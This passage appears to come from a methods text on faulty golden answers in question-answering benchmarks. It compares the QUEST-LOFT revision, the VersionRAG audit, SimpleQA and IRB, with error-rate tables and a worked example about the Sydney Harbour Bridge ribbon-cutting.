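Scales and colleagues estimate, from the rise in scores after the revision, that a third or more of the earlier "errors" came from golden answers that were wrong or debatable. In the original study, a system that reads the whole collection found all the golden answers for 28% of questions. With the revised answers, a similar system found them all for 50%. A system that first searches for relevant passages went from 35% to 55%. Each change removes about 31% of the failures, slightly below the estimate. The researchers also merged passages from the same Wikipedia page, which may have made the task easier and caused some of the rise.

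The revised answers still favour the systems that took part. Unlabelled answers count as "no match", so a later system loses precision if it finds a correct answer that was missing from the pool. The collection has only 328 possible answers, which limits this problem, but it would be more serious on the full QUEST, which has more than 325,000.

The researchers also knew that they were judging their own systems' answers, and they report no measure of agreement between judges. Hiding the source of each answer from the judges would reduce the risk of bias. The checking work grows with the number of questions and the number of different answers, and Scales and colleagues suggest that checking of this quality is practical for a few hundred questions.

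### How to report the errors that remain

None of these methods removes every fault, so a benchmark's users need an estimate of how many remain. Stuhlmann and colleagues published a good one for the two datasets in their VersionRAG study, which contain 1,416 questions about different versions of software documentation and British laws. A language model wrote the questions and golden answers.

The 120 items in their audit were chosen at random, ten from each of six question types in each dataset. Two annotators followed written definitions of four labels: correct, wrong, ambiguous (which included partly right answers) and unverifiable. They recorded the place in the documents that justified each label. Both annotators judged the 40 items that depended most on the order of versions and agreed on 39.

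The two wrong and two partly correct answers give a combined rate of 3.3%, with a 95% interval of 1.3–8.3%, so the true rate could be more than twice as high.

The table sets this audit beside the two others. The intervals for SimpleQA and IRB are calculated here with the same formula.

| Dataset | Items checked | Faulty | 95% interval | What counted as a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 1,000 | 2.8% | 1.9–4.0% | A third person's answer revealed a problem |
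| IRB | 200 | 5.5% | 3.1–9.6% | An unclear question, or an answer that was wrong or not unique |
| VersionRAG's datasets | 120 | 3.3% | 1.3–8.3% | A golden answer that was wrong or only partly correct |

The intervals overlap and the definitions differ, so the table does not show which method produces the most accurate golden answers.

Stuhlmann and colleagues also reported that both wrong answers were in the software dataset and came from putting versions in the wrong order, so version order is the next thing for a designer to check. The software dataset is larger than the legal one and had more faults, so weighting the results by size raises the combined fault rate slightly, to 3.7%.

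The team published the sample, the labels and the definitions, so others can repeat the audit. It did not correct the faulty answers before scoring its systems. The best system reached 94.4% on the software questions, and some of the remaining 5.6% could be due to faulty golden answers.

### One question, four golden answers

Suppose a designer wants to ask "Who cut the ribbon at the opening of the Sydney Harbour Bridge?" Jack Lang, the premier of New South Wales, was due to cut it on 19 March 1932. Before he could, Francis de Groot rode up on a horse and slashed it with a sword. The police arrested de Groot, officials retied the ribbon, and Lang cut it.

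With SimpleQA's method, two people might give different names, and the question would fail the check. The writer could fix it by adding "officially". With reference facts, the designer would ask for an account of the ceremony. IRB would start from a cited sentence about de Groot and keep it only if the cited page was still online and supported the claim. With the QUEST-LOFT method, the researchers would leave the question unchanged and judge every name that the old dataset or a system had given.

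| Method | Question | What the benchmark records as G |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Who officially cut the ribbon at the opening of the Sydney Harbour Bridge? | Jack Lang |
| Reference facts | What happened at the opening of the Sydney Harbour Bridge? | The bridge opened on 19 March 1932. De Groot slashed the ribbon. The police arrested him. Officials retied the ribbon. Lang cut it. |
| IRB | Who slashed the ribbon with a sword at the opening of the Sydney Harbour Bridge? | Francis de Groot, with the cited page |
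| QUEST-LOFT revision | Who cut the ribbon at the opening of the Sydney Harbour Bridge? | Match: Jack Lang. Debatable: Francis de Groot. |

An output that names only Lang is correct for the SimpleQA and QUEST-LOFT versions and wrong for the IRB version. Its recall against the list of reference facts is one in five. If the designer had pooled the list from models' answers and no answer had mentioned the arrest, the list would contain only four facts, and the same output's recall would be one in four.
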